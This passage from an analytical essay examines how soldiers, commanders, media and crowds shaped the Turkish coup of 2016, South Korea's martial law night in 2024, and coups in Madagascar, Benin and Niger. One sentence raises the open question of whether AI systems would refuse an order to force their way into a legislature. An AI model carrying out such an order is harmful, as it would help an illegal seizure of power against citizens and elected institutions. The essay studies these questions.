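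In November 2020 a court sentenced 337 of the 475 defendants in the Akıncı trial to life in prison, including 25 F-16 pilots, according to DW's *Turkey issues life sentences over failed 2016 coup* (2020). The Deccan Herald reported that the evidence included recordings of the pilots talking to the control tower. Some of the verdicts are contested. A lawyer quoted by BreakingNews.ie said her clients, trainee pilots in their mid-twenties, had fought the coup by locking themselves in a room.

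The jets killed people in Ankara, but they could not hold ground. Over Istanbul's Taksim Square, F-16s flew so low and fast that their sonic booms scattered the crowd, and a colonel told the group that the planes had worked. The soldiers there soon asked for help again. Police then caught some of them, and the rest fell back. In the morning, loyal pilots bombed Akıncı's runways.

### One channel among many

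During Turkey's earlier coups, the country had only the state broadcaster, as the investigative group Bellingcat points out in its analysis of the messages. By 2016 it also had several private news channels, so Luttwak's point about the dozen broadcasters applied. The plotters held TRT and could broadcast their announcement, but viewers could change channel and watch the prime minister contradict it.

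The plotters do not seem to have thought through how to take private channels off the air. One of their first targets in Istanbul was the city's disaster coordination centre, which Bellingcat suspects they took to cut off broadcasting. At 10:29 p.m. a colonel reported that they had succeeded, but the private channels were still broadcasting. Around midnight, just before or after the declaration was read, another colonel wrote that someone still had to silence private television. Over the next few hours the group discussed sending men to the channel NTV, shelling the antennas on Çamlıca hill and asking the air force to strike broadcasters. In Ankara the plotters attacked the satellite operator Türksat. According to the Constitutional Court, they aimed to stop television and the internet across the country.

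To seize each private channel, the plotters had to get soldiers past the traffic to another building. They sent 17 men towards CNN Türk by helicopter. Soldiers took the studio nearly three hours after Erdoğan's call, and viewers watched the takeover live, which made it look as if the plotters did not yet control the country.

Hande Fırat, CNN Türk's Ankara representative, put Erdoğan's video call on television, which made it common knowledge that he was alive and free. In Singh's theory, a broadcast needs to create this kind of common knowledge. Few viewers in 2016 had reason to suspect that the call was fake. The choice of channel also helped. CNN Türk belonged to a media group that the government had often attacked, and Esen and Gumuscu argue that the channel's decision to give Erdoğan airtime made his secular opponents much less likely to back the coup. All three opposition parties in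 parliament condemned the coup.

But few of those opponents seem to have joined the crowds. In a survey in Istanbul eleven days later, 83 per cent of the people who had gone out before Erdoğan's call said they had voted for the AKP, and 57 per cent were party members. Among those who went out after the call, 90 per cent were AKP voters. The party had begun mobilising its members before the call, and its local branch in Mamak contacted 105,000 of them by text message and social media within about half an hour.

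Esen and Gumuscu say that social media stayed unrestricted that night, but the magazine Fortune (2016) reported in a headline that Turkey was blocking Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. Any block had little effect, since users posted half a million tweets with anti-coup hashtags between midnight and 4 a.m. The mosques did not depend on the internet. An officer complained that they were whipping up the public and asked whether there was any way to stop them, and the group managed to silence one mosque.

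The private channels also affected the plotters, who spent the night watching them. Officers kept telling the group that the media were still broadcasting and spreading lies. One worried about online reports that the chief of staff was under arrest, which he thought were meant to unsettle the troops. Another asked whether Habertürk was right to report that a general on their side had been killed. This was probably Semih Terzi, whom a soldier had shot at special forces headquarters on the orders of that force's commander. By Akar's account, his captors at Akıncı lost hope as the television showed soldiers laying down their weapons on the bridge and Erdoğan speaking to a crowd at the airport. Akar had good reason to portray himself as calm and his captors as shaken, but the plotters' messages suggest much the same mood.

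### What the WhatsApp group could do

The group had 144 officers, according to Daily Sabah's *Coup plotters' messages shed light on a dark night* (2016). Bellingcat identified two brigadiers and eleven colonels, and thinks other groups covered the rest of the country. Members reported what they had taken, and Çelebioğlu passed the news to Ankara. Cutting the mobile networks would have stopped the AKP's text messages but also cut off this group.

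The group chat was a poor way to run an operation. Three minutes after the first announcement, a major asked people to stop answering every message because it was distracting. Officers were still asking for one another's numbers after midnight. The colonel who took the army's logistics base could arrange three meals a day for the soldiers, but he wrote that he did not know the overall plan and that someone who did should come, and nobody replied. A lieutenant-colonel relaying orders from Ankara had to ask where the AKP's Istanbul office was.

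As the night went on, the messages became mostly requests for armoured vehicles and helicopters. The usual reply was that reinforcements were on their way. Orders to fire on the crowds came from Ankara in capital letters, under the name of that lieutenant-colonel, Muzaffer Düzenli. Daily Sabah reported that he later claimed the plotters had taken his phone and must have written the messages themselves.

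### The general who would not read the statement

The plotters wanted Akar to make the coup look like an act of the whole army. Their martial-law directive presented their council as acting within the chain of command. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *How a live broadcast with Akar was canceled*, they expected him to address the country live on TRT if he could be persuaded to join. Akar says that Rear Admiral Ömer Harmancık read him the declaration at Akıncı and asked him to sign it and read it on television, and that he refused.

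Harmancık testified at his trial that nobody was holding Akar by force, according to the Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey's military chief not held by force* (2017). In 2025 a former adviser to Akar told a retrial court that the general was still giving orders at headquarters that night. If these defendants are right, the official account of who was involved needs revising. Other officers would still have seen much the same thing, because Akar never appeared on television to support the coup.

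The plotters' declaration on TRT, the state broadcaster, named no leaders, so an officer who heard it could not tell whether he was being asked to follow the chief of staff or a few colonels. The indictments list 38 members of the plotters' Peace at Home Council, of whom only one was a full general and 20 were colonels or lieutenant-colonels.

The plotters captured the heads of the armed forces' main branches. Commandos landed by helicopter at a wedding in Istanbul and seized the air force commander. Capturing these men stopped them from giving orders but did not give the plotters their authority. Most commanders one level down were free and were soon on the telephone.

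The most important of these in Istanbul was General Ümit Dündar, who commanded the First Army. From 10:09 p.m. the group repeatedly asked whether anyone had caught him. He and the commander of the 66th Brigade kept calling officers who had joined the coup, and the officers told one another not to answer. One major tried to lure Dündar to a military school by pretending that he had lost control of a subordinate. Dündar drove to within 700 metres of the first bridge and turned back. Yeni Şafak reported that the prime minister later made him acting chief of staff. The appointment gave loyal officers a superior whose orders they could safely follow. At 1:06 a.m. the newspaper published his statement that only a small faction was involved.

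Other commanders also refused. The plotters told the head of the 2nd Corps that the general staff had ordered him to send troops, but he would not. The 5th Corps held back its units and began assembling a team of about 100 men, which the plotters assumed was meant for them. The Aegean Army told its units to move only on its own orders. When the commander of the 66th Brigade ordered his men to withdraw, a colonel announced that he was taking over and the men would stay.

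### Why it failed

Despite the leak and the chief of staff's precautions, the plotters captured him and took most of their first targets in Istanbul within two hours, which suggests that the leak alone did not decide the outcome. It did make them start before the planned time of 3 a.m., when the roads would have been clearer and fewer people would have been awake to see the prime minister on television. At that hour they might also have caught more of the commanders who later refused to join them. But a general who refused to send his corps at midnight might also have refused at dawn.

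Erdoğan's escape is a better explanation, though not a complete one, because some of the resistance started before he spoke. The prime minister had spoken 85 minutes earlier, and party members were already out. Still, Bellingcat finds that most units in the group were asking for help after Erdoğan's call. One captain told investigators that at about 11 p.m. a general had asked him for the coordinates of a presidential building on a bay near Marmaris, so the plotters may not have known where Erdoğan was. If they had caught him before he spoke, officers would have had to choose sides without knowing whether he was alive.

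The private media made Erdoğan's escape matter much more. They also broadcast the prime minister and pictures of surrendering soldiers to an audience that included the plotters. The refusals inside the army are harder to attribute to the media, since commanders could telephone each other.

The plotters' shortage of senior officers fits those refusals best. Esen and Gumuscu find that the plotters were mostly brigadiers and colonels. The police and courts arrested 151 of Turkey's 358 generals and admirals, but those arrests were part of a much wider purge, so they don't show how many senior officers backed the coup. The case does not help to choose between Luttwak's theory and Singh's, since the plotters lacked both the troops and the credibility that senior allies bring.

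Esen and Gumuscu give the crowds much of the credit. In *Turkey Has Had Lots of Coups. Here's Why This One Failed*, Cook (2016) similarly blames the plotters for misjudging how the country had changed. The messages support this in several places. In Sakarya, a lieutenant-colonel wrote that if his men opened fire they would hit three or five people and still not keep the rest out. But shooting did clear the stock exchange for a time, and nobody had come to relieve the units that crowds overran. Two battalions were supposed to come from the 5th Corps in Thrace, west of Istanbul. The corps commander stopped one, and police stopped the other at a barricade and arrested its commander.

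For most of the generals, it is impossible to tell whether they refused because they had seen the crowds, since the later messages have no times on them and their order is uncertain. Dündar is an exception. The plotters were already trying to arrest him at 10:09 p.m., and by 10:19 he was telephoning to find out what their units were doing, before the prime minister had spoken and two hours before Erdoğan's call. This is one reason to think the coup was in serious trouble within the army before the crowds could have had much effect, and that the crowds then made it very hard for the plotters to recover.

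## South Korea, 2024: a president's orders and the soldiers who received them

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on television and sent soldiers and police to the National Assembly. The Assembly voted the measure down about two and a half hours later, and Yoon withdrew it before dawn. Yoon was the commander-in-chief, so soldiers normally had to obey his orders. The Turkish plotters of 2016, by contrast, had captured the chief of the general staff but could not get him to speak for them.

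The president's attempt was a self-coup. South Korea's constitution lets the president declare martial law in a war or a similar emergency, but he may not suspend the National Assembly, and a majority of its 300 members can end martial law. The opposition Democratic Party controlled the Assembly, which had proposed 22 impeachment motions against his officials and was cutting his budget. The martial law decree banned all Assembly activity.

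South Korea is also a good test of Luttwak's view that coups are very difficult in the most developed states, where soldiers judge for themselves which orders are proper. Kim Yong-hyun, who became defence minister in September 2024 and helped plan the declaration, had said much the same at his confirmation hearing. He called talk of martial law out of date and asked legislators whether they thought the military would even follow such an order.

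### The night of 3 December

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:00 p.m. | Yoon and Kim Yong-hyun tell two police chiefs about the plan |
| 10:27 p.m. | Yoon declares martial law on television |
| 10:28 p.m. | Kim Yong-hyun orders the arrest of several politicians |
| 10:48 p.m. | Special forces first ask to fly helicopters into Seoul |
| 11:04 p.m. | Police block every entrance to the Assembly |
| 11:25 p.m. | The martial law commander bans political activity and claims control of the media |
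| 11:31 p.m. | The helicopters receive clearance, according to testimony |
| 11:50 p.m. | Helicopters approach the Assembly |
| 12:36 a.m. | Soldiers break windows and enter the main building |
| 12:48 a.m. | The Assembly opens an emergency session |
| 1:02 a.m. | All 190 members present vote to lift martial law |
| 1:11 a.m. | Soldiers begin to withdraw |
| 4:26 a.m. | Yoon announces that he will lift martial law |
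| 4:30 a.m. | The cabinet approves the end of martial law |

The operation used about 1,580 troops, 107 vehicles and 12 helicopters, according to a defence ministry report that an opposition legislator obtained. That is about a fifth of the personnel in the Turkish general staff's first count, but Yoon's main target was a single building.

### Waiting for clearance

The Capital Defense Command controls the restricted airspace over Seoul, so the special forces' helicopters needed its permission. Its chief of operations, Colonel Kim Moon-sang, refused three times. According to Asia News Network's *Who do the soldiers stand for?*, this delayed the troops by more than 40 minutes. The stated reason for refusing was that the purpose of the flights was unknown. Meanwhile, Colonel Kim's commander, Lee Jin-woo, was sending troops to the same building. Apparently nobody had told the operations staff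 why the helicopters were coming.

Accounts differ on how long the aircraft waited. Kang and Kim (2026), in *On the day martial law was declared*, used a transcript of the helicopters' radio messages. In it, the command tells the helicopters to hold at about 10:59 p.m. and clears them at about 11:11, 12 minutes later. According to testimony, the first request for permission came at 10:48 and the clearance at 11:31, a delay of 43 minutes. Staff may have asked before the aircraft were ready, which would explain the different starting times but not the different clearance times.

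The flight times fit the later clearance better. According to the same transcript, a helicopter carrying a second group of soldiers took 20 minutes to fly to the Assembly from the special forces' base at Icheon, south-east of Seoul. An aircraft already near the city and cleared at 11:11 should have arrived by about 11:30, but the helicopters approached the Assembly at about 11:50.

The second group landed at 1:14 a.m., 12 minutes after the vote, and the helicopter left about three minutes later. If these soldiers had landed 12 minutes earlier, they would have arrived as the Assembly was voting, and 43 minutes earlier would have put them there at 12:31, half an hour before the vote. The airspace was only one cause of the delay, since the pilots at Icheon also had to ask why nobody was boarding.

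### From the president to the chamber door

At 10:30 p.m. Kim Yong-hyun held a video conference with senior commanders and threatened to punish insubordination. The Asia Business Daily's *"Seizing Parliament Is Equivalent to Treason" Yoon Suk Yeol Sentenced to Life* reports that the Seoul Central District Court found he had only hinted at their missions beforehand because he worried about security and possible resistance. The generals guessed what he meant and felt bound to obey, though they also thought the plan might never be carried out.

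The Special Warfare Command, under Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-keun, had the most important job. Two days later, the vice defence minister told parliament that Kim Yong-hyun had ordered troops to enter the Assembly and keep lawmakers out (The Korea Times, 2024). Kwak passed this order on partly as a question. One of his field commanders later said Kwak had asked whether he could keep 150 lawmakers out (The Korea Times, 2024). The number mattered because lifting martial law required 151 votes.

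As it became likely that enough members would get in, the defence minister repeatedly urged Kwak to act. Kwak passed the minister's impatience on to his field commanders but did not tell them to do anything specific. According to The Korea Times (2024), he told them, "I'm at my wit's end. Assess the situation immediately."

Yoon also telephoned Kwak personally. The Constitutional Court found in *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling* (2025) that Yoon told Kwak and others that the Assembly did not seem to have a quorum yet, and told them to have soldiers break down the doors and drag out the people inside. Investigators put these orders between 12:40 and 12:50 a.m., when the session was about to start or had just begun.

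Kwak said on 6 December that he had judged the order clearly illegal and told his troops not to enter the chamber. This account served his own interests, and he gave it to two opposition legislators. Brigadier General Lee Sang-hyun, who had sent about 250 soldiers from the 1st Special Forces Brigade, supported part of it. Lee confirmed that there had been orders to remove the lawmakers, by breaking down doors or cutting the electricity, and that Kwak had told units not to hand out live ammunition. The criminal court gave Yoon credit for ordering the troops not to carry live ammunition, so that restraint may not have come from Kwak alone.

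Other officers stalled instead of openly refusing. Asia News Network describes field commanders who sensed that the instructions were wrong and delayed passing them on to subordinates. Many soldiers did not know their destination until they were on the way, and some said they learned of martial law from the news. Troops heading for an election commission training centre drove slowly or stopped at rest areas. According to a legislator's report, some soldiers sent to the commission ate noodles at a convenience store, and a brigadier general assaulted a major who had questioned the orders.

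A cautious commander in Algiers in 1961 could stay out of the revolt by doing nothing, but under Yoon, doing nothing meant disobeying a lawful superior. Officers who did not want to carry out an order but were afraid to refuse it could act slowly instead. The motives for slowness are hard to establish afterwards, since an officer who was merely confused has an incentive to say he was protecting democracy.

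The generals' accounts conflict as well. Asia News Network describes as ambiguous their answers about whether Yoon ordered soldiers to drag lawmakers out. Park An-su, the army chief of staff whom Yoon had made martial law commander, denied ordering more troops from the Capital Defense Command. But The Asia Business Daily's *Generals Involved in Martial Law Whose Testimonies Contradict Each Other* reports that an operations officer testified that there was an order to check how many people were available.

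Yoon telephoned the order to clear the chamber, and even his declaration lacked the written, countersigned document that the constitution requires. An aide drew one up afterwards. The prime minister signed it, then asked for it to be destroyed in case it caused more trouble.

The police followed orders more closely than the soldiers did. Yoon called their national chief, Cho Ji-ho, six times, and Cho ordered a complete blockade of the Assembly. His officers had briefly let people through before closing the gates again. Some lawmakers climbed the wall, and others never got in. The head of the Assembly's police guard, Mok Hyun-tae, kept restricting access even after staff protested, but also quietly let certain lawmakers through.

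### The arrest list and the power cuts

The court found that Kim Yong-hyun had read Yeo In-hyung, the head of the Defense Counterintelligence Command, a list of 14 people to arrest. That command is the successor to the merged security command that Chun Doo Hwan used in his rise to power in 1979. The first targets were Assembly speaker Woo Won-shik, opposition leader Lee Jae Myung, and Han Dong-hoon, who led Yoon's own party.

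Yeo's men needed help to find the politicians they were to arrest. At 10:53 p.m. Yoon called Hong Jang-won, the first deputy director of the National Intelligence Service, and told him to support the arrests. Hong testified that he thought Yoon had lost his mind. He refused, and Yoon later fired him. Cho, the police chief, said that he had also ignored Yeo's request to track the politicians, because tracking them was illegal and arrests needed a court warrant. But Cho still carried out the unlawful order to blockade the Assembly. Arrest teams set out but did not detain the politicians.

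The order against the media got even less far. According to Yoon's indictment, he told the interior minister, Lee Sang-min, to have the power and water cut off at two newspapers, *Hankyoreh* and *Kyunghyang Shinmun*, the broadcasters MBC and JTBC, and a polling company. Lee called the police chief at 11:34 p.m. and the head of the fire agency three minutes later. The fire chief passed the message to his deputy, who asked the head of Seoul's fire service only to cooperate with any police requests. At 11:50 the fire chief called to ask whether the police had been in touch. He later testified that no one took any action.

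Yoon could try to silence several newsrooms by telephone, whereas the Turkish plotters had to fly soldiers to CNN Türk to take it off the air. But he still needed officials to act on his call. There is little sign that he tried to shut down the internet. When the web portal Naver had problems, the company blamed heavy traffic, and the science ministry said it had received no requests related to martial law.

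### What people could see on their phones

Lee Jae Myung began livestreaming on YouTube at about 10:50 p.m. while travelling to the Assembly. He told 70,000 live viewers that martial law had no justification, urged citizens to gather at the Assembly, and filmed himself climbing over a fence to get in.

Seventy thousand viewers are only about one in 700 South Koreans, but Lee faced a much easier coordination problem than Juan Guaidó, whose video in Venezuela Singh had dismissed for reaching too few people. Guaidó needed officers to take sides without knowing what their colleagues would do. Lee needed 151 legislators to reach the Assembly. They all knew the building and the rule, and once inside they could count each other. The governing party's floor leader, Choo Kyung-ho, called its members to party headquarters instead, but 18 of them voted at the Assembly.

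Phones and cameras also let the public watch the soldiers. A livestream by the news site OhmyNews showed an opposition spokeswoman grabbing at a soldier's rifle and asking whether he was ashamed. In the helicopter transcript, a crew member warns that reporters are approaching. It is hard to say how much the cameras changed the soldiers' behavior, because some soldiers had begun to stall before they met a crowd.

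News of the vote probably had a clearer effect. At 1:08 a.m., Speaker Woo told the troops to leave. They started withdrawing three minutes later, more than three hours before Yoon agreed to lift martial law. The vote gave officers a lawful reason to stop, so they didn't have to decide for themselves whether the president's orders were valid.

### The judgments

The Constitutional Court heard 16 witnesses and unanimously removed Yoon from office on 4 April 2025. In the commentary *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading*, Hong, a serving South Korean judge, stresses that the court rejected Yoon's claim that he had declared martial law only as a warning.

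On 19 February 2026 the Seoul Central District Court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection. It held that declaring martial law does not ordinarily amount to insurrection, but sending troops to stop the Assembly from functioning for a considerable time does. Kim Yong-hyun received 30 years, Cho 12 and Mok three. Noh Sang-won, a retired intelligence commander who had discussed the plans with Kim, received 18.

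On 21 September 2026 the same district court sentenced the generals to prison: Yeo for 18 years, Lee Jin-woo for 15, the military intelligence chief Moon Sang-ho for 12, Park An-su for ten and Kwak for nine, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026).

Yoon's life sentence is under appeal. The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026) reported on 5 November that the Seoul High Court would rule on 26 January 2027. The special counsel has again asked for the death penalty. A separate seven-year sentence is final. It covers the denial of cabinet members' right to deliberate, the false proclamation document and the use of presidential guards to resist arrest, according to the Los Angeles Times' *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026).

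These outcomes change what an officer who receives such an order in future can expect. Kwak had testified against Yoon, and the defence ministry disciplined him less severely than the other generals, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Defense intel chief dismissed from military over martial law declaration* (2026). He still received nine years in prison. The ministry dismissed the colonel whose aviation group had flown in the troops, as The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of National Defense Severely Disciplines Special Warfare Command Generals and Officers* reported. Kim Moon-sang, the colonel who had kept the helicopters waiting, became a brigadier general, according to KBS World's *Ex-Marine Investigator Promoted to Brigadier General*. The district court said that all this had eroded trust within the military and police about obeying superiors.

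### How near it came

The motion passed with 39 votes to spare, so it would have failed, at least for the moment, if police and soldiers had kept out 40 of the members who voted. Yoon and his minister had made no plan to withdraw the troops, and the court found that they meant to paralyse the Assembly for a considerable time. An officer from the Capital Defense Command later testified that he had heard Yoon considering a second declaration (Lee, 2025, *Former South Korean president Yoon considered 2nd martial law declaration*).

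Even if Yoon had stopped the vote, he would have had to hold the Assembly against a growing crowd, using soldiers who were already stalling. He was therefore much closer to stopping the vote than to governing by decree.

The district court thought the measures "too crude and poorly prepared" to have come from long planning, and dated Yoon's decision to use force to 1 December. There is some evidence of earlier preparation. The field commander who described Kwak's question about the 150 lawmakers also said that in April and May his troops had practised flying helicopters to an island in central Seoul. Yoon is also appealing a 30-year sentence over drone flights towards North Korea, which prosecutors say he ordered to create a pretext for martial law. The two judgments are not easy to reconcile, although Yoon could have wanted martial law for months and still planned it badly.

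Poor preparation best explains why the soldiers arrived late, but preparation was poor partly because the planners expected resistance. In March 2024 Shin Won-sik, then defence minister, had opposed the idea when Yoon raised it over dinner. His replacement, Kim Yong-hyun, told his commanders only part of the plan. This made it harder for them to object in advance, but it also left the helicopters without clearance and the troops without clear missions.

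By 12:40 a.m. transport was no longer an obstacle for the soldiers. About 300 military personnel entered the building, opposed mostly by aides and staff with furniture and fire extinguishers. Park (2026), in *2 years later, Assembly security officer recounts holding off martial law troops*, interviewed a security officer who had held on to two soldiers as they pushed past. Special forces willing to hurt people could probably have reached the chamber before the vote. The Constitutional Court credited the speed of the vote to citizens' resistance and to soldiers and police who carried out their duties passively.

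The delay over Seoul gave legislators time to assemble, and without it there might have been no session. In the last 20 minutes, though, the vote depended on the soldiers' unwillingness to force their way in. Yoon and his defence minister had made that unwillingness more likely because they wanted the chamber cleared but also tried to limit the use of force. It is still very uncertain whether AI systems would refuse an order to force their way in.

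## Madagascar, Benin and Niger, 2025–2026: a support corps, a television studio and an air base

Yoon started with the legal right to command South Korea's army. Between October 2025 and August 2026, soldiers without that right moved against their rulers in Madagascar, Benin and Niger, and only those in Madagascar took power. Each group got hold of something different. In Madagascar, a corps that handles the army's paperwork and supplies declared itself the army's headquarters. In Benin, the plotters announced their victory from the state television studio. In Niger, special forces fought for most of a day at the country's main air base.

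### Madagascar: a new headquarters for the army

Protests over power cuts and water shortages began in Madagascar's capital, Antananarivo, on 25 September 2025 and spread to other cities. The UN's human rights chief counted at least 22 deaths, according to the BTI Project, though the government denies the figure. President Andry Rajoelina dismissed his government, but the protests continued. On 11 October, soldiers from a unit called CAPSAT joined them. The unit's full French name means roughly "corps for personnel administration and administrative and technical services".

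CAPSAT had said it would refuse orders to shoot, according to AFP's *Madagascar army unit claims control, president says power-grab underway* (2025). Its soldiers clashed with gendarmes and escorted crowds into the capital's May 13 Square, according to Outlook India's *Madagascar President Warns Of Attempted Coup As Elite Soldiers Defect*. By the next day, its officers had announced in a video that all orders to the army would now come from their headquarters. They also chose a new chief of the army staff, General Demosthene Pikulas. The armed forces minister gave Pikulas his blessing at the installation, according to DW's *Madagascar* (2025). Rajoelina called these actions an illegal attempt to seize power. A military source told Reuters that Rajoelina left the country that Sunday on a French military aircraft, but France did not confirm this.

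The legal steps came afterwards. On 14 October the National Assembly impeached Rajoelina for having fled, and CAPSAT's commander, Colonel Michael Randrianirina, announced that his unit had taken power and suspended the constitution. International IDEA's *Madagascar* (2025) records that the High Constitutional Court handed him the president's powers even though he had suspended the court. He took office as interim president on 17 October and promised elections within two years. ISS's *The Madagascar upheaval* calls the episode a "coupvolution". By Powell and Thyne's definition it was a coup, despite the crowd's approval, because soldiers illegally removed a sitting president.

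CAPSAT is an unlikely unit to bring down a government because it does not fight on the front line. According to DW, it handles personnel management, administrative support, logistics and technical services. Teresa Nogueira Pinto, an Africa analyst quoted by the magazine ADF, says it also controls communications and has the advantage of being stationed near the capital. Neither source mentions the army's weapons stores, so it is uncertain whether CAPSAT could have kept ammunition from other units.

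CAPSAT's hold on supplies does not seem to have decided the outcome. Neither DW nor ADF describes units running short of fuel or going unpaid, and Rajoelina was gone within about two days of the defection, too soon for a shortage to have much effect. The French generals in Algiers, by comparison, measured their stocks in weeks or months. Other officers may have worried about being cut off later, but they had a more obvious reason to take CAPSAT seriously.

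CAPSAT had also backed a revolt in 2009, when Rajoelina, then the mayor of Antananarivo, led tens of thousands of people in protests against President Marc Ravalomanana and took his place. According to DW, a report by the Small Arms Survey suggests that Ravalomanana fell without a violent coup, because he lost control of the security forces. Nogueira Pinto concludes that "when CAPSAT moves, the game is over". If most officers believe this, they will expect any coup that CAPSAT joins to succeed, and their expectation will help it succeed.

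The protests also made staying loyal less attractive. In the earlier example, an officer with G = 2, P = 6 and D = 4 joined a coup if he thought it had a better than even chance of succeeding. Suppose now that staying loyal means firing on a crowd, which lowers his payoff by 2 whichever side wins. Staying loyal is then worth −4s − 2 instead of −4s, and the threshold for joining falls from 6/12 to 4/12, or one in three. The crowd in Antananarivo therefore made joining more attractive, whereas the crowd in Moscow in 1991 made it less attractive, because there the plotters were the ones who would have had to shoot civilians.

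Protests alone had not removed Rajoelina in more than two weeks. CAPSAT's work alone probably does not explain his fall either, since the corps presumably did much the same work between 2009 and 2025, and both times it brought down a president, mass protests were under way. The corps may have had a motive for some time. Rose Mumanya, a political risk analyst, told DW that business and political elites with links to it had grown suspicious of Rajoelina over the previous three or four years. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Cloaked in a Cause* goes further and argues that officers planned a coup and used the protests to make it look legitimate. The speed of events is consistent with a planned coup, but also with officers improvising once the president had fled.

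The coup probably succeeded because the protests made it harder for officers to stay loyal and CAPSAT's defection showed them which way the army was going. CAPSAT's part in running the army may also have made its claim to be the new headquarters more believable, since other units already depended on its services. Randrianirina also gave the other forces a reason not to resist. The charity Money for Madagascar (2025) reported that his ruling council would include gendarmerie and police officers, although gendarmes had clashed with his men three days earlier.

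The political scientist Juvence Ramasy, quoted in ADF's *Malagasy Upheaval Shows Coup Problem Is Continental* (2025), describes the takeover as a "corrective" coup, in which officers claim to be correcting a president's mismanagement. The protesters celebrated at first, but the coup researchers Salah Ben Hammou and Jonathan Powell warned that soldiers often stage such coups to contain a revolution. The constitution requires an election within 60 days of a vacancy, but Randrianirina tentatively set one for late 2027.

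### Benin: eight soldiers on television

At about 2 a.m. on Sunday 7 December 2025, soldiers in Cotonou, Benin's seat of government, attacked the home of General Bertin Bada, the head of President Patrice Talon's military cabinet. Bada escaped, but the attackers fatally wounded his wife, according to the official account quoted in 21st Century Chronicle's *Revealed*. The military command asked the Togbin base to send help. When the base was slow to react, the command sent Colonel Faïzou Gomina of the National Guard there. The command realised it was facing a mutiny only after the mutineers took him hostage. They also captured General Abou Issa, the army's chief of staff.

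Their leader, Lieutenant Colonel Pascal Tigri, had headed the National Guard's Special Forces Group since January, according to RANE's *Benin's Foiled Coup Signals Strengthening Franco-Nigerian Coordination in West Africa* (2025). His men attacked Talon's residence, and the Republican Guard drove them off after a fierce fight. According to AFP's *French special forces helped Benin after attempted coup* (2025), the Republican Guard's commander, Colonel Dieudonné Djimon Tevoedjre, estimated that there were about 100 mutineers, with armoured vehicles.

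Eight soldiers with assault rifles then appeared on state television and announced that Talon was no longer president. They complained about worsening security in the north, unfair promotions and the neglect of dead soldiers' families. A source close to Talon told AFP, in a report carried by Modern Ghana, that the plotters "only control the television". In fact they also had Togbin and two senior officers, but they did not have Talon or the rest of the army.

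One lieutenant colonel believed for a while that the coup had succeeded. At about 9 a.m. he wrote "Congratulations Mr. President" to Tigri in a WhatsApp group that included several other officers. He went on trial in June 2026 for glorifying a crime against the state, and pleaded not guilty. According to Benin Web TV (2026), he told the court that he had telephoned Issa and Gomina and got no answer, then seen an armoured vehicle in his street. He was on very bad terms with Tigri, who thought him too loyal to Talon, and he feared the vehicle had come for him.

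The defendant does not dispute that he sent the message, but he has an obvious motive to say he acted out of fear. If his account is true, it supports Singh's view that officers side with the likely winner whatever they think of him. It also suggests that capturing Issa and Gomina had an effect the plotters may not have intended. The two men's silence helped convince another officer that the government had fallen, even though neither had told anyone to support the coup.

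Most of the army stayed loyal. According to SaharaReporters' *President Talon Reveals How Benin Republic Foiled December 7 Coup* (2025), Talon said that all the barracks contacted the general staff within minutes to ask for orders, and that detachments came from Allada and Ouidah. A senior general directed operations from France. Talon naturally wanted to present his army as united, but Tevoedjre also said that other units had supported the guard without waiting for orders and had spent the day retaking strategic points in the city. Loyal troops disabled an armoured vehicle outside the television station, and the mutineers withdrew to Togbin.

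### Who rescued Talon?

According to a Nigerian presidency statement reported by Oso, Nnorom and colleagues (2025), in *Democracy Survives*, Benin first asked Nigeria, its much larger neighbour, for immediate air support, and in a second request asked for surveillance and rapid intervention from the air under Beninese direction. It also requested ground troops for missions that its own commanders approved. Nigeria sent fighter jets and soldiers. Its deployment was part of an operation by a regional bloc, the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS), that also included forces from Ghana, Ivory Coast and Sierra Leone, according to Ford (2025), in *Benin*.

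Nigeria said in its statement that its jets helped drive the plotters out of the television station as well as the camp, but Benin's President Talon said he decided on an air strike at around noon, after the mutineers had retreated to Togbin. Nigeria carried out two strikes on their armoured vehicles, according to AFP's *Benin president says bulk of military not behind failed coup* (2025). Tevoedjre also says the strikes came late in the day, when the mutineers were already in the camp, so the jets probably did little to free the television station.

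Talon wanted foreign aircraft because Benin had none that could destroy one or two vehicles without endangering everyone around them. The Togbin camp is in a residential area, and soldiers inside were telephoning to say that they had nothing to do with the mutiny. Talon thought his own army would win, but he expected that if it attacked the camp with its own weapons, it would kill soldiers who had not joined the plot.

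President Emmanuel Macron's office confirmed that France had also helped with surveillance, observation and logistics, but would not say whether French troops took part. Tevoedjre said that French special forces had come from Abidjan, in Ivory Coast, to mop up after the Beninese army had done the main work. RANE cites a report by the magazine Jeune Afrique that Macron had pleaded with Nigeria's president, Bola Tinubu, to act.

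How much the intervention mattered depends on how many officers were still undecided by the afternoon. *Benin's failed coup*, a Modern Ghana article by the scholar who maintains the Colpus coup dataset, argues that the intervention convinced anyone still undecided that the loyalists would win. The congratulatory message shows that at least one officer had misread the situation at 9 a.m. But hours before the strikes, the mutineers had failed to capture the president, and the barracks were already taking orders from the general staff. So the intervention probably shortened the siege and saved lives without changing the result.

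Talon says that Tigri came to the telephone during the siege and asked the government not to bomb his men (Adanle 2025, *At one point, we had Tigri on the phone*). Tigri then left the camp by car in civilian clothes. The two hostage officers regained their freedom at Tchaourou, more than 350 kilometres from Cotonou. The military authorities were still circulating a list of wanted men in July 2026 (Tognon 2026, *Bénin : la traque des suspects du putsch manqué se poursuit*).

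The episode fits Powell and Thyne's definition of a coup because the plotters were soldiers who openly tried to remove the president. Talon refuses to call it one, saying that it had no popular support and that no significant part of the army joined it. The definition requires neither, and the plotters' lack of support explains why they failed.

### Niger: a day at Base 101

General Abdourahamane Tiani commanded Niger's presidential guard until July 2023, when he overthrew the elected president, Mohamed Bazoum. He justified the coup largely by citing Bazoum's failure to defeat jihadist insurgents. On the night of 28–29 August 2026, soldiers who had been fighting those insurgents turned against Tiani.

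Most of the rebels seem to have come from the BSR-COS, an elite special forces unit that the junta created after its own coup. allAfrica's *Niger* (2026), a report on the later purges, quotes an opponent of Tiani who said the unit had about a thousand members. The National's *Niger crushes mutiny attempt at key airbase* (2026) reported that state media put the number of rebels in the hundreds. Several came from garrisons in the south-west, where the fighting against the jihadists is worst.

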